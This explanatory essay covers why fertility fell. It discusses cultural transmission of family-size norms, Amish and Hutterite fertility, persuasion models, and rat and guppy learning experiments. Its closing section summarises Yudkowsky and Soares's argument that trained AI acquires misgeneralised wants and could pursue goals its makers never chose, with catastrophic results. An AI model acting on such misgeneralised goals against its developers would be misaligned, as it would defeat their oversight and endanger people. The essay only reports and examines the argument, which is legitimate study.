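In the Ethiopian villages, women did not continue their education after marriage and there were no jobs outside farming, so schooling could hardly have increased the earnings they gave up by having children. Alvergne and colleagues think that educated women knew more about contraception or had been influenced by their teachers. But Ethiopian parents may have hoped that schooling would help their children leave farming.

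In Poland, a woman's contraceptive use was associated about as strongly with her neighbours' education as with her own. This suggests a cultural influence, because her neighbours' education doesn't raise her own wages. But places with many educated people may also have better schools and jobs, which would give parents an economic reason to invest more in each child.

### Relatives and co-workers

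Researchers have also studied whether one person having a child leads others to have one. Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum (2026), in *Low Fertility Around the World*, review these studies and conclude that people typically have 0.1 to 0.6 more children for each additional child in their reference group, such as their neighbours or relatives. This range is rough because some of the studies measured the chance of a birth rather than the number of children.

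One Dutch team got round the reflection problem by using births to colleagues' siblings. Suppose Beth's sister has a baby, which makes Beth more likely to have one. Beth's colleague Anna has never met the sister, so if Anna also becomes more likely to have a baby, Beth's example is a plausible reason. The team found that a colleague's baby raised a person's odds of having a first child two to three years later by about 7 per cent.

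Co-workers can also make each other less likely to have children. A Danish study estimated that their influence reduced the share of people who had a child by 5 percentage points. Nakakuni and colleagues point out that co-workers may compete for promotion, and that an employer may struggle if several take leave at once. Most workplace studies also end before people have finished having children, so they can't rule out that a co-worker's baby only leads someone to have the same number of children sooner.

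People can learn from relatives without copying them. In Norway, parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, and researchers used this to estimate the effect of an additional sibling. Growing up with one led men to have 0.26 more children but women to have 0.23 fewer. The researchers suggest that girls saw how little time a larger family left their mothers.

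In China, by contrast, daughters seem to have followed their mothers closely. For each fewer child a mother had because of the One-Child Policy, her daughter had 0.67 fewer. But these daughters were born in the 1970s and spent most of their own fertile years under the policy, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers separated its effect on mothers from its direct effect on daughters.

In Nakakuni and colleagues' simple model of conformity, a couple's number of children is a weighted average of the number they would choose on their own and the number usual in their circle. If they would choose three, one is usual in their circle, and conformity has a weight of 0.4, they will have 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 children on average. If five is usual, they will have 3.8. They would choose three on their own in both cases, so here too people can follow their neighbours without coming to want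 the same number of children.

We could better tell whether people had absorbed a preference or were responding to social pressure if they left their social circle. Studies of immigrants' children come close. American-born daughters of immigrants had about 0.2 more children for each additional child per woman in their father's country of birth. They lived among Americans and faced American wages and prices, so many had probably absorbed a preference at home. But some must have had grandparents and neighbours from the old country who still expected large families.

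A norm can also lower fertility without being about family size. Among rich countries, fertility tends to be lower where more people believe that young children suffer when their mothers go out to work. A woman who believes this and also wants a career may decide to have one child or none. Such comparisons can't show that the belief causes lower fertility, but Nakakuni and colleagues found that attitudes to childcare tended to remain associated with fertility after they allowed for income and other norms.

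### Women who stop using contraception

Models of cultural evolution usually treat contraception as something people adopt once and keep. Alvergne and Stevens trace this assumption to the models' mathematics, which came from population genetics, where nobody loses a gene after inheriting it. But people have to keep using contraception. In Matlab, nearly one in five women who used it in one year were not using it the next, and more than a quarter of non-users had started.

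Many women stop using contraception because they want another child. A woman who uses contraceptive injections for two years, has a baby and then resumes the injections may have wanted four children all along. In rural Gambia, women use contraception to recover their strength between births. The studies in Ethiopia and Poland counted women who had ever used contraception, so a woman who spaced out six births and a woman who had only two children would both count as users.

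Other women stop using contraception although they still want to avoid pregnancy. About one in five women worldwide who have ever used a modern method have done this, most often because of side effects such as heavy bleeding. In Ethiopia, women with anaemia are more likely to stop because of side effects, but no more likely to stop for other reasons. These women have learned from experience that a particular method makes them ill, but their goals have not changed back.

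Women who have side effects from contraception may tell their friends. In Nigeria, frightening beliefs about contraception were more common in communities where more women used it, which suggests that some of these beliefs began with real side effects. A woman who uses contraception can therefore discourage her neighbours from using it as well as encourage them, even if they all want the same number of children.

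## Why closed religious communities kept large families, and how small families spread

Amish women in North America have just over six children on average, although they live among people whose total fertility rate is about 1.66. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, estimated Amish fertility in two ways and got nearly the same result. For one estimate, they pooled 71 directories that Amish communities print for their own use, which list 54,731 households. For the other, they identified likely Amish respondents in a large national survey, mainly by their language, a variety of German called Pennsylvania Dutch.

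Amish teenagers have fewer babies than other American teenagers, and unmarried Amish women have almost none. Amish women have more children overall because more of them are married and because they have more children once they marry. At current rates, a woman married throughout her fertile years would have about four children in the general population and seven or eight among the Amish. Among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers on farms without telephones, who probably belong to the strictest churches, she would have eleven. Stone and colleagues found no sign that these couples limited births, and only modest signs that other Amish couples did.

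Amish families were once a little larger. According to Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018), women born in the first half of the twentieth century in the Amish settlement of Geauga, Ohio, had more than seven children, and later generations had fewer.

The Hutterites, whom Coale's project used as its standard for unlimited births, have changed much more. Like the Amish, they descend from the Anabaptists, a radical Protestant movement of the sixteenth century, but they own property in common and live in colonies of about a hundred people. Hutterite women used to have more than ten births each. By 1990 they had 4.8, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*.

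### What the Amish keep out

The Amish trade with their neighbours and use modern hospitals, but they avoid higher education and most mass media. The strictest churches allow telephones only in emergencies, and few Amish households openly keep a computer. Shetler and Anderson (2025), in *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, report that no more than 200 outsiders have joined since about 1930. Between 80 and nearly 100 per cent of Amish children stay Amish, depending on the church.

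Amish preachers praise large families, and Amish society rewards them. A couple gain standing when they marry and again when their first child arrives, and single people and childless couples have no equivalent way to earn it. A man can become a church leader only if his family seems orderly, which presumes a wife and several children. Young people who copy the most respected men will therefore copy large families. Many researchers use prestige bias, the tendency to copy respected people, to explain falling fertility, but it can also keep fertility high.

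Shetler and Anderson looked for this kind of influence among 5,706 households in Holmes County, Ohio. In strict churches, older couples who lived near a church leader had had more children than those who lived further away. In lenient churches, the same was true of couples still in their main childbearing years. The pattern did not appear among younger couples in strict churches or older couples in lenient ones. People also choose where to live, so this is weak evidence that the leaders' example led couples to have more children.

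The simplest fixed-drives account struggles to explain why the Amish have large families, since they presumably inherit the same sex drive as their neighbours and could buy the same contraceptives. The account does better if the inherited drive is for status, because Amish people gain status by having children. A cost-benefit theorist can point out that Amish children leave school early, so they cost less and start work sooner. Farm labour can't be the whole reason, though, since most Amish households no longer farm. Amish rules both keep out new ideas and make children less expensive, so the Amish example can't show which matters more.

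### A model of births and persuasion

A simple model can show how much outside influence might matter. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose a share *p* of adults hold a small-family norm and have *b* children each, while everyone else has *B*. Children start with their parents' norm. In the new generation, the share who hold the small-family norm is

*s* = *bp* / (*bp* + *B*(1 − *p*)).

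Each young person without the norm then meets one peer at random. The peer holds the norm with probability *s* and, if so, wins her over with probability *h*. The share after these meetings is

*s* + *h*·*s*(1 − *s*).

With *B* = 5, *b* = 3 and no peer influence, a norm that half the adults hold falls to 37.5 per cent in one generation and 26 per cent in the next. While the norm is rare, births multiply its share by about *b*/*B* and persuasion multiplies it by about 1 + *h*, so it spreads from a few people only if (*b*/*B*)(1 + *h*) is greater than 1. In this example *h* must exceed 0.67, which means more than two in three of these meetings must end in a conversion.

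A weaker influence can still spread the norm once it is common. If *h* is 0.5, the norm dwindles when few people hold it but spreads once more than 62.5 per cent do. When almost everyone holds it, the remaining large families have 1.67 times as many children as the rest but lose half of them to persuasion. That leaves 0.83 times as many, so large families continue to disappear. If *h* is below 0.4, large families keep enough of their children to recover, however common the norm is.

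Children in a closed community may learn to want small families from the people they meet outside it. At an ordinary high school, nearly all of an Amish girl's classmates would come from small families, even if such families were rare at home. Her parents keep that share near zero by keeping her out of the school. The community can also grow even if some children leave. If 15 per cent leave, a couple with six children still adds about five people to the next Amish generation, and those who leave may well be the ones who would have wanted fewer children.

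The model assumes that small-family people persuade others but are never persuaded themselves. If large-family people were equally persuasive, peer influence would move the same number of people in each direction and have no net effect. So *h* is best read as a net advantage in persuasion, and a theory of falling fertility has to explain where that advantage comes from.

### Teachers, schooling and conformity

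Boyd and Richerson argued that small families spread through status, because people who win scarce posts tend to have fewer children but more imitators. In their model, Colleran explains, such people become "cultural parents" instead of biological ones.

In 2004, Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman modelled the effect of schooling. In their model, parents pass on a preference for education, and as average education rises, children learn more from teachers and less from their parents. People with few children have more time to reach teaching posts, so they are over-represented among teachers. Ihara and Feldman found that even a slight over-representation could make small families spread, provided that education strongly affected who taught whom.

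Their successors put peer influence and conformity into the same framework. In Denton, Kendal and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*, the trait that spreads is acceptance of contraception. The chance that a peer converts someone is

*h*·*s*·(1 + *γe*)·[1 + *ψ*(2*s* − 1)],

where *s* is now the share who accept contraception, *e* the share who prefer more schooling, *γ* the boost that schooling gives to persuasion, and *ψ* the strength of conformity. With *γ* and *ψ* at zero, this is the same peer influence as in the simple model above. The conformity term reduces conversions while fewer than half of people accept contraception and increases them afterwards.

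Children in this model have two parents, which makes a large difference. Suppose couples have three children if both accept contraception, four if only one does and five if neither does. A rare accepter will almost certainly marry someone who doesn't accept it. If half of their four children take after the accepter, she passes the trait to two children, while each parent in a five-child family passes the alternative to two and a half on average. The accepter's disadvantage is now a fifth instead of two fifths, and *h* needs to exceed only 0.25.

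Schooling can then determine whether acceptance spreads. With *h* = 0.3, *ψ* = 0.4 and *γ* = 1, conformity cuts the effective strength of influence to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 when accepters are rare, so acceptance dies out. If 40 per cent of people prefer more schooling, the effective strength rises to 0.18 × 1.4 = 0.25, just enough for acceptance to spread.

Other models of this kind have similar results. In Colleran's summary, Elhanan Borenstein and colleagues found that small-family norms could reach poorly educated groups through contact with educated ones. Laurel Fogarty and colleagues predicted that the spread of norms would not lower fertility where people learned little from their peers.

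These models show that small families could spread by imitation despite their disadvantage in births, but they explain the speed less well. Even if every meeting with someone who held the norm converted the other person, a rare norm would grow by only 60 per cent a generation in the two-parent example, and would take about five generations to go from 1 per cent of people to 10 per cent. If like-minded people married each other, it would take about thirteen. Real declines in family size have been much quicker, so people must have learned from many others during their lives, or something such as a newspaper or a change in costs must have influenced many people at once.

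### Do respected people have smaller families?

Most of these models work only if high-status people have fewer children than others. This is often true after fertility has fallen, but before the decline wealthier people usually had larger families, as Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues acknowledge in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits* (2020). Among the Amish, church leaders still tend to have more children than ordinary members. Under these conditions, imitating successful people should have raised fertility or kept it high.

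Ihara and Feldman's point about time is a partial answer, because it gives influential people a reason to have small families. But it applies only where there are positions that reward time spent away from children. Having only one child may help a schoolteacher or a company lawyer, but it would not help an Amish bishop. In the Ethiopian villages, where there were no jobs outside farming, Alvergne and colleagues found no sign that women copied prestigious friends. The assumption about status may hold only after schools and offices have changed what people must do to be admired.

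A switch by educated women from large families to small ones could also have helped small families overcome their early disadvantage. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition* uses data from 40 developing countries in the second half of the twentieth century to study how family size passes from mothers to daughters. If educated women have the most children before the decline, their many daughters will also tend to be educated. When educated women then start having small families, this large generation of daughters can switch too. For a time, daughters' family sizes resemble their mothers' less, and fertility falls faster. Later, when educated women come from small families, the resemblance returns and the decline slows.

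The models' other main assumption about births is that the trait lowers fertility from the start. Kramer, Hackman and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of family planning on fertility behaviour across the demographic transition*, followed Maya women's births over 90 years and found that contraception had little effect on family size at first. Women began using it only near the end of their childbearing years, apparently because they were unsure whether a small family would benefit them. For such women, accepting contraception would hardly reduce the number of children they had, so the idea could spread easily.

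The assumption that small families leave fewer descendants in the long run has better support, from Goodman, Koupil and Lawson's *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012). In the population they studied, small families could not have spread only by being passed from parents to children.

### Fewer deaths and fewer relatives

There are two other theories of why persuasion began to outweigh births when it did. Wodarz and colleagues note that death rates usually fall before birth rates. In their model, a population is close to the limit its surroundings can support, so most births succeed only when a death makes room. Large families quickly fill the gaps when many people die each year. As deaths fall, they have fewer gaps to fill, while people with small families go on persuading others at the same pace.

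The simplest version of the model has exact death-rate thresholds. Suppose that, with unlimited room, large-family people would have 10 births per 100 people a year and small-family people 6, and that the coefficient for net persuasion is 2 on the same scale. Small families then disappear if more than about 3.3 people in 100 die each year, and replace large families if fewer than 2 do. Between those rates, both persist. In more elaborate simulations, Wodarz and colleagues reproduced a large fall in fertility within one to three generations.

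This is a clever explanation of why deaths usually fall before births, but France is an obvious exception, since births there fell well before deaths did. The model also depends on people with the small-family trait being more influential. If nobody has an advantage in persuasion, a lower death rate does not help the trait spread.

Lesley Newson and her colleagues looked instead at whom people talk to. Relatives, unlike friends and colleagues, have an inherited interest in one another's children. People who move away for work or school hear less from relatives, so they may gradually hear less encouragement to have children. A couple may come to believe, for example, that every child needs a bedroom, and stop at two children because their house has three bedrooms. Newson and her colleagues argue that even a slight difference between relatives' advice and other people's could change a society's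 norms after enough conversations.

*Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2006) tested whether the difference exists. In the study, 379 women read about Nicola, who was wondering whether to have a baby, and wrote the reply of an older woman, Barbara, who was either Nicola's mother or a friend. Nicola's circumstances also varied; for example, she might be a contented career woman, or want a child with a husband who was dying. The women then gave their own opinion. Those who had written as her mother were more inclined to favour whichever choice would serve Nicola's reproductive success, even when that meant waiting.

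The random assignment is a strength, and the finding about waiting suggests that the women were not just repeating the cliché that mothers want grandchildren. But they were advising an imaginary daughter. Many were university staff or graduates, or listeners to a BBC radio programme for women, and their views may not resemble those of a nineteenth-century mother. Colleran also warns that relatives' real effects on fertility vary a great deal. For example, a grandmother may want more grandchildren, or she may find it tiring to look after the ones she already has.

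The anthropologist Paul Turke proposed a rival theory, that relatives matter because they help look after children. Parents who live far from their families have to do more themselves, so each child is a greater burden. Both theories predict large families among the Amish, who spend most of their lives close to home. Hutterite colonies should have kept large families for the same reasons.

### The Hutterites stop earlier

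The whole colony influenced Hutterite children as they grew up. *Hutterite Families* describes kindergartens that put the community before the family, followed by schooling from age six to sixteen that prepared children for the Hutterite way of life. In most of the models, learning from non-parents spreads small families, but among the Hutterites it passed on the old rules. The Hutterites opposed birth control, and *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* reports that married women born up to the early 1900s had about ten children each.

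The decline began with women born in the early 1930s. Sato (1994), in *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population*, used a church book to trace women in one of the three main Hutterite groups. The decline came mainly from married women having fewer births after the age of 30. Women were also marrying later, but this could not account for so steep a fall. Women born in the early 1930s turned 30 in the early 1960s, which fits the date the researchers Rod Janzen and Max Stanton give for the start of the decline.

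Janzen and Stanton mention higher rates of defection as one cause of the decline in Hutterite family size. Defection seems unlikely to have started the decline, because about 98 per cent of Hutterites were still staying into the 1970s, according to Anabaptist World. That is a higher share than among the Amish, whose families shrank much less, so keeping members was evidently not enough to keep families large.

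Steven Nolt, who directed the first detailed Hutterite census, suggests that housing may have contributed. An Amish family can add a room to its house, but a Hutterite family lives in a colony built to a standard plan. Land may matter too. When a colony approaches 150 people, it has to buy land and build a new one, and each Hutterite family already has less than half the land of a typical prairie farm family, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia.

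These costs fall mainly on the colony. A couple who stop at five children save their neighbours more than themselves, so their own savings alone don't explain why they would stop. The colony may have come to approve of smaller families as land grew scarce, or women may have got the idea from outside. Women may also have long had reasons to stop, such as their health, and come to think that stopping was allowed. Sato did not settle the causes, and we can't choose between these explanations without records of what the women wanted.

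Hutterites kept their relatives, schools and religion close, yet their births per woman halved in about thirty years. This is a problem for any theory that relies on isolation alone. Isolation may still have helped keep families large, because even after the decline, 4.8 births per woman was far above the level in the surrounding population.

### Whether large families will return

If children of large families tend to have large families themselves, people from such families would make up a growing share of each generation, and fertility might eventually rise again. Some writers therefore think that low fertility is temporary and that groups like the Amish will one day make up much of the population.

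Parents and children usually resemble each other only weakly in family size. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes a nineteenth-century study of the British upper classes in which correlations between mothers' and daughters' family sizes ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. Even at 0.21, a mother's family size would account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in her daughters'.

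Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, describe the link between parents' and children's family sizes as substantial and growing. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after accounting for social background, the link was only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for women born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of rich countries had found a stable or rising link.

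None of these correlations measures heritability, the share of the differences between people that reflects differences in their genes, because parents also give their children a religion, a neighbourhood and an example to follow. If the resemblance between parents and children is mostly learned, it can disappear within a generation, as it did for many Hutterites, whereas a mostly genetic resemblance may survive a change of fashion.

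Kolk and colleagues modelled what happens if the resemblance is learned. Colleran explains that they separated the kind of life a person prefers from the life the person actually adopts, and started with 80 per cent of people open to a low-fertility life. In their first model, children copied their parents' preferences faithfully. Small families spread at first, but large ones always became dominant again because people who resisted the new way of life had the most children. In the second model, people could hold several preferences and differ from their parents. Small families then lasted, as long as new ways of life that discouraged child-rearing kept appearing, because people who resisted the attraction of a career might still be drawn to one of the others.

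A high-fertility group can still shrink if too many of its children leave. If women have four children each and half of those children leave, only two per woman remain, which is slightly below replacement. The Amish are well above replacement. Their population was about 410,955 in June 2025, about 10,000 more than a year earlier, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025). Shetler and Anderson expect it to approach one million by 2050. At last year's growth rate of 2.5 per cent, it would be closer to 760,000 by then, and would take more than 250 years to reach the present population of the United States.

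Few trends in family size have lasted that long. A 1950 projection of Hutterite numbers based on ten births per woman would soon have been badly wrong. In the forum discussion *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, one participant argues that the Amish may be selecting for conformity and community spirit, not for a desire to have children, because people who dislike the rules leave and those who stay are good at following them. If farmland became too expensive or the state required more years of schooling, the community might come to favour smaller families, and its unusually obedient members would have fewer children.

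### Misfiring habits and weaker selection

The economist Robin Hanson is gloomier about culture as a whole. His Overcoming Bias post *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* gives two explanations for falling fertility. The first is that habits that once helped people reproduce now misfire because they respond to misleading cues. The second is that the process that used to weed out harmful norms has become much weaker over the past few centuries, so misfiring habits last longer and norms are freer to drift or to slip back towards older inherited inclinations.

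Hanson lists nine ways in which habits may misfire. For example, contraception lets people enjoy sex with fewer births, the pursuit of status leads them to move to cities and spend longer in education, and pensions replace children as support in old age. The list includes several of the usual explanations. Contraception fits the fixed-drives account, pensions fit the cost-benefit account, and his suggestion that modern media raise people's expectations by showing them high-status lives could fit the learned-goals account.

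Hanson's two explanations can both be true, since something has to go wrong before selection can correct it. To estimate how much selection has weakened, he asked five AI language models how much faster societies would correct such misfirings if cultural evolution were as healthy as it used to be. The median answer was about 5.5 times, so he estimates that a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. These numbers are guesses made without measurements, and five similar guesses are not five independent pieces of evidence. One reader, a 30-year-old who wanted children, objected to this use of AI but said the misfiring stories exactly matched their own worries.

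Another reader asked why high-fertility subgroups did not reassure Hanson, since cultural selection is already doing what he wants if some groups grow while others shrink. The Amish are a good example and a reason to doubt that selection has stopped. But a group must keep its norms for many generations before its growth can change a whole society. The Hutterites kept nearly all their members and still gave up very large families within a generation or so.

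## Animal experiments on learned wants and copied mistakes

Researchers can tell from birth records that people had fewer children, but rarely whether they wanted fewer. In a laboratory, experimenters can control what a rat has eaten, how hungry it is and which other rats it has met, then test what it wants by seeing what it will work for. These experiments can show what an inherited drive contributes to an animal's wants, and whether experience changes those wants. They can't explain falling fertility, because no other animal plans a family as people do.

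### Full rats that kept working for food

A hungry rat usually works harder for food than a full one. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull built a theory on the idea that hunger drives the rat to work. His contemporary Edward Tolman argued that an animal must eat a food both when hungry and when full to learn how good it is in each state. Psychologists now call this incentive learning.

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an experiment in which Bernard Balleine tested Tolman's idea. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Half of them had eaten the same pellets earlier, when they had plenty of other food. After training, he let some rats from each half eat freely and kept the others hungry. He then gave all of them the lever and counted how often they pressed it. He supplied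 no pellets during this test, because a full rat could have found out by eating them that it no longer enjoyed them.

Full rats that had eaten the pellets only when hungry pressed as often as hungry rats did. The only rats that pressed less were full ones that had previously eaten the pellets when full. Both groups of full rats had the same training and were in the same state, so the difference came from what they had learned about the pellets.

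The result also holds in reverse. According to *Animal emotion*, Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for food and then made some of them hungry. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry.

Lopez and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirst. They gave 32 rats three half-hour sessions with a flavoured drink, either when the rats were thirsty or when they had plenty of water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. In the final test the lever produced nothing. The table shows the rats' presses in that test as a percentage of those in the last training session.

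| When the rats had first tried the drink | Tested thirsty | Tested with plenty of water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When thirsty | 53 | 107 |
| With plenty of water | 66 | 40 |

Each group had only eight rats, so the percentages are imprecise, and the differences among the three higher figures could be due to chance. The difference between those three groups and the fourth, at 40 per cent, is statistically significant. Rats that had tried the drink when they had plenty of water pressed less only when they again had plenty of water. They had learned that the drink was worth less in that state, rather than coming to dislike it in general.

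A further experiment tested whether the rats were thinking of a particular drink. Each of 24 rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another, having already tried one drink when thirsty and the other when not. The rats were then tested when they were no longer thirsty and neither action produced anything. They worked less at the action that had earned the drink they had tried when not thirsty. A general loss of drive would have reduced both actions equally, so the rats must have remembered which action led to which drink and valued the drinks differently.

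### How a drive becomes a want

In this research, a habit is a response that a situation triggers regardless of what the result is worth. Balleine's comparison suggests that a full rat that keeps pressing for food is acting on an outdated value, even though it seems to be acting out of habit. If pressing had been only a habit, eating the pellets earlier on a full stomach would not have changed it.

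Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, explain how the inherited and learned parts fit together. Hunger affects how good food feels when a rat eats it. The rat associates that feeling with the food, and the remembered value later guides its actions. Experimenters have found the same need for direct experience with illness, warmth and sex. Rats that had learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room kept avoiding it in a cold room until they had felt its heat there. Young rats did not look for food when hungry unless they had eaten while hungry before.

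The rats in these experiments acquired a new value for an old goal rather than a new goal, and their inherited responses to food and water determined that value. This supports part of the fixed-drives account. But Lopez and colleagues conclude that states such as thirst "exercise minimal direct control" over what a rat does to get something, so a drive does not determine in advance what the animal pursues. If the human desire for status works in a similar way, which these experiments did not test, people have to learn what brings status where they live, whether that is a large family or a career.

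Animals sometimes adjust to a new state without this kind of learning. A LessWrong post, *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, describes rats that were short of salt and acted as if they knew salty water would be good, although they had never tasted it in that state. Burton and Balleine's account may explain this. It distinguishes actions an animal takes to get something from its reactions to a signal, such as approaching a light that comes on before food. These reactions can change as soon as the drive does. But rats trained while thirsty have also pressed more for sugar water than for salty water as soon as they were hungry, so the distinction does not explain every exception.

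### Working for a signal

An experiment by Parkinson and colleagues comes closer to showing a new goal. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) uses it to argue that animals can learn new ends, not only new means to the ends they were born with. Rats first learned that a visual signal came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them sugar water with a chemical that made them sick, so they no longer valued the sugar water. Finally, the rats could press a lever that produced the signal but no sugar water.

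They pressed it anyway, though they should have stopped if they wanted the signal only as a step towards the sugar water. Rigoli concludes that the signal had become valuable in itself. He suggests that this kind of learning evolved because it saves effort. An animal could not work out how every action would eventually affect its survival, so it helps to value things that have usually led to food. People may come to value money in the same way.

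This is good evidence that an animal can keep pursuing something after losing interest in what first made it worthwhile. It's less clear that the new goal would last, because rats gradually stop working for a signal that keeps appearing without any reward. The new want also still began with an inherited one, since the sugar water gave the signal its value. Writers on AI debate the same issue when they argue about people's taste for ice cream.

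### Learning to eat pepper

The rats in these experiments learned from their own meals, but rats can also learn what to eat from one another, as Bennett Galef found in a long series of studies. In a typical experiment, one rat eats a flavoured food and then spends time with a second rat that has not tasted it. The second rat later chooses between that food and another, and tends to prefer the one its companion ate.

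Galef (1989), in *Enduring social enhancement of rats' preferences for the palatable and the piquant*, reported that after eight half-hour meetings with a companion that had eaten a food, rats preferred that food for more than a month. Contact with the food alone was not enough to produce this preference. The meetings could also overcome rats' normal aversion to peppery food.

How much contact a lasting preference requires is less certain. Galef and Whiskin (1998), in *Determinants of the longevity of socially learned food preferences of Norway rats*, found that a single meeting had only a short-term effect. But in a later experiment, they found that one half-hour meeting influenced a rat's choices for at least a month. Rats that met a companion on two successive days, after it had eaten a different food each day, preferred both foods a month later.

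The rats were still looking for food, so they had not acquired a new goal. But they had come to value a particular food, and in the case of pepper this new preference went against an inherited taste. This is clearer evidence of a changed preference than most of the village studies provide. A woman in Bangladesh may have avoided contraception because her neighbours would censure her, whatever she privately wanted, but pressure from a companion doesn't explain why a rat still chooses that companion's food a month later.

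Rats respond to the smell of a food combined with carbon disulphide, a chemical in rats' breath. A piece of cotton carrying both has much the same effect as a live companion, so the rat need not notice whether another rat has eaten the food and survived. This makes it less likely that the rat had only learned that the food was safe and that its tastes had not changed.

Rats also seem to learn uncritically. *Effect of demonstrator reliability and recency of last demonstration* describes an experiment in which rats ate what a companion had eaten and then received an injection that made them ill. They later avoided that flavour, but they relied on companions' choices of other foods as much as before, even when the companion was the one whose choice had preceded their illness.

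A companion's example could shift how much a rat ate of one food relative to another, but inherited tastes still limited the effect. The more cayenne experimenters added to a food, the less the example affected how much of it a rat ate.

### The long way to the feeder

Learning from others can also preserve a bad solution. In *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy*, Laland and Williams (1998) trained small groups of fish to swim to a feeder. Some groups learned a short route and others a roundabout one that took more energy. The experimenters then replaced the trained fish one at a time with untrained fish, until none of the original fish were left.

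Three days after the last trained fish had gone, the groups' routes still depended strongly on what the first fish had learned. Untrained fish that had swum with companions trained on the long route were slower to learn the short route than fish that foraged alone.

The experiment shows how a disadvantageous custom can persist after all the animals that started it are gone. Brown and Webster (2025), in *Fishy culture in a changing world*, warn that wild fish may be caught in such a "cultural trap" if conditions change at their traditional feeding or breeding grounds. That would be an evolutionary mismatch even though neither the fish's inherited drives nor what they were looking for had changed.

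A group could keep to the long route without any fish preferring it, because guppies like to stay together and each newcomer joined fish that were already going that way. Brown and Laland (2002), in *Social learning of a novel avoidance task in the guppy*, found a similar effect when fish had to escape through one of two exits. Untrained fish used the same exit as their trained companions, but once the companions had gone, they used either one. They had learned to escape quickly but not to prefer a particular exit.

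There is evidence that individual fish do learn to prefer particular routes to food. *Who follows whom?* (1998) reports that three trips with a shoal were enough for a guppy to learn such a preference. Guppies that had followed trained companions along a longer route have also taken it when tested alone. They may have learned a habit or a mistaken belief about the best route, but either would be a way of getting food and not a new goal.

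The long route may also have been less of a mistake than it looks, because a wild guppy that leaves its shoal to look for a shortcut risks meeting a predator alone. If so, fish should copy more where predators are common, but *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies* gives a reason to doubt this. The experiment included guppies bred for three generations from fish that had survived predators. In a safe colour-choice learning test, these guppies relied on their own experience, while guppies from protected lines used what they had seen another fish do on a screen.

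The experiment suggests that a few generations of selection can change how much an animal copies. But guppies with the same inherited tendency to copy will take the long route or the short one depending on which other guppies they meet, so you can't predict a guppy's route from that tendency alone.

### From food to families

All these experiments used simple tasks, and many used few animals. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* also reports incentive learning in mice, but one of the groups it compares had only five mice. The animals chose between foods, levers or routes, and none had to give up offspring for something it had learned to want. Brown and Webster note that fish copy one another's choice of mate, but this copying affects which partner a fish has, not how many young it tries to raise.

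Inheritance also affects which lessons an animal can learn from others. Laboratory-raised monkeys with no fear of snakes came to avoid them after watching a film of a wild-born monkey reacting to one. When experimenters edited the film so that the monkey seemed to fear a flower, the viewers did not learn to fear flowers. People may similarly learn some family norms more easily than others, but we can't determine which from an experiment on monkeys' fear of snakes.

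Animals in these experiments could also discover their mistakes quickly. A guppy that tries the short route reaches the food sooner, and a rat that falls ill avoids the flavour it just ate. But a couple who stop at two children never find out how many descendants they would have had with six. They may notice that they have more money or less help in old age, but they can't infer much about their inclusive fitness from either. People could therefore keep a copied family size for much longer than a guppy would keep taking the long route.

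Reasoning is a larger difference. Rigoli suggests that people might turn several concrete wants into an abstract one. Someone who has learned, through other people's approval, to attend religious services, wear traditional clothes and obey their parents may conclude that what matters is respecting tradition, and then pursue that in new situations. A person might likewise come to value being a responsible parent, and reason that two children are enough. Rigoli acknowledges that this is speculative and untested, and it seems hard to test on rats.

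## Whether people's goals were revealed or built: the argument over evolution and AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that advanced AI built with current methods would kill everyone. One of their main reasons is an analogy with human evolution, in which contraception is a standard example. The argument, which they develop in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has roughly six steps:

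1. Natural selection favoured whatever helped genes to spread, and nothing else.
2. It worked by giving people wants, such as hunger, lust and affection for children, that led to descendants under past conditions.
3. People therefore care about food, sex and children, but not about spreading their genes.
4. When technology lets people get what they want with fewer descendants, they use it.
5. Training an AI resembles natural selection, because both adjust the inside of a system according to how it behaves. An AI will therefore also acquire wants that fit its makers' aims only under the conditions of its training.
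6. A much more capable AI will find ways to satisfy those wants that its makers would never have chosen.

Yudkowsky set out evidence for the third step in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. Before the twentieth century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so nobody could have pursued it deliberately. People also feel no instinctive disgust at condoms, and their pleasure in sex doesn't depend on whether it could lead to a baby.

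Yudkowsky and Soares use sperm banks to test whether men want to spread their genes. According to figures collected in *Ethical sperm donation*, the average donor at a large Danish bank could assume he had fathered 25 children, and one donor on an American registry appeared to have more than 200 by 2013. Donors don't have to raise these children. If men wanted as many genetic descendants as possible, they would compete fiercely to donate, but few show any interest. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

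Men may pass up sperm banks because past conditions did not select for people who thought up new ways to have descendants. This is more plausible than the idea that people try to spread their genes but can't work out every unusual way of doing it. A reply to *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, an essay its author later marked as deprecated, points out that a sperm bank is too obvious an opportunity for that to be the explanation.

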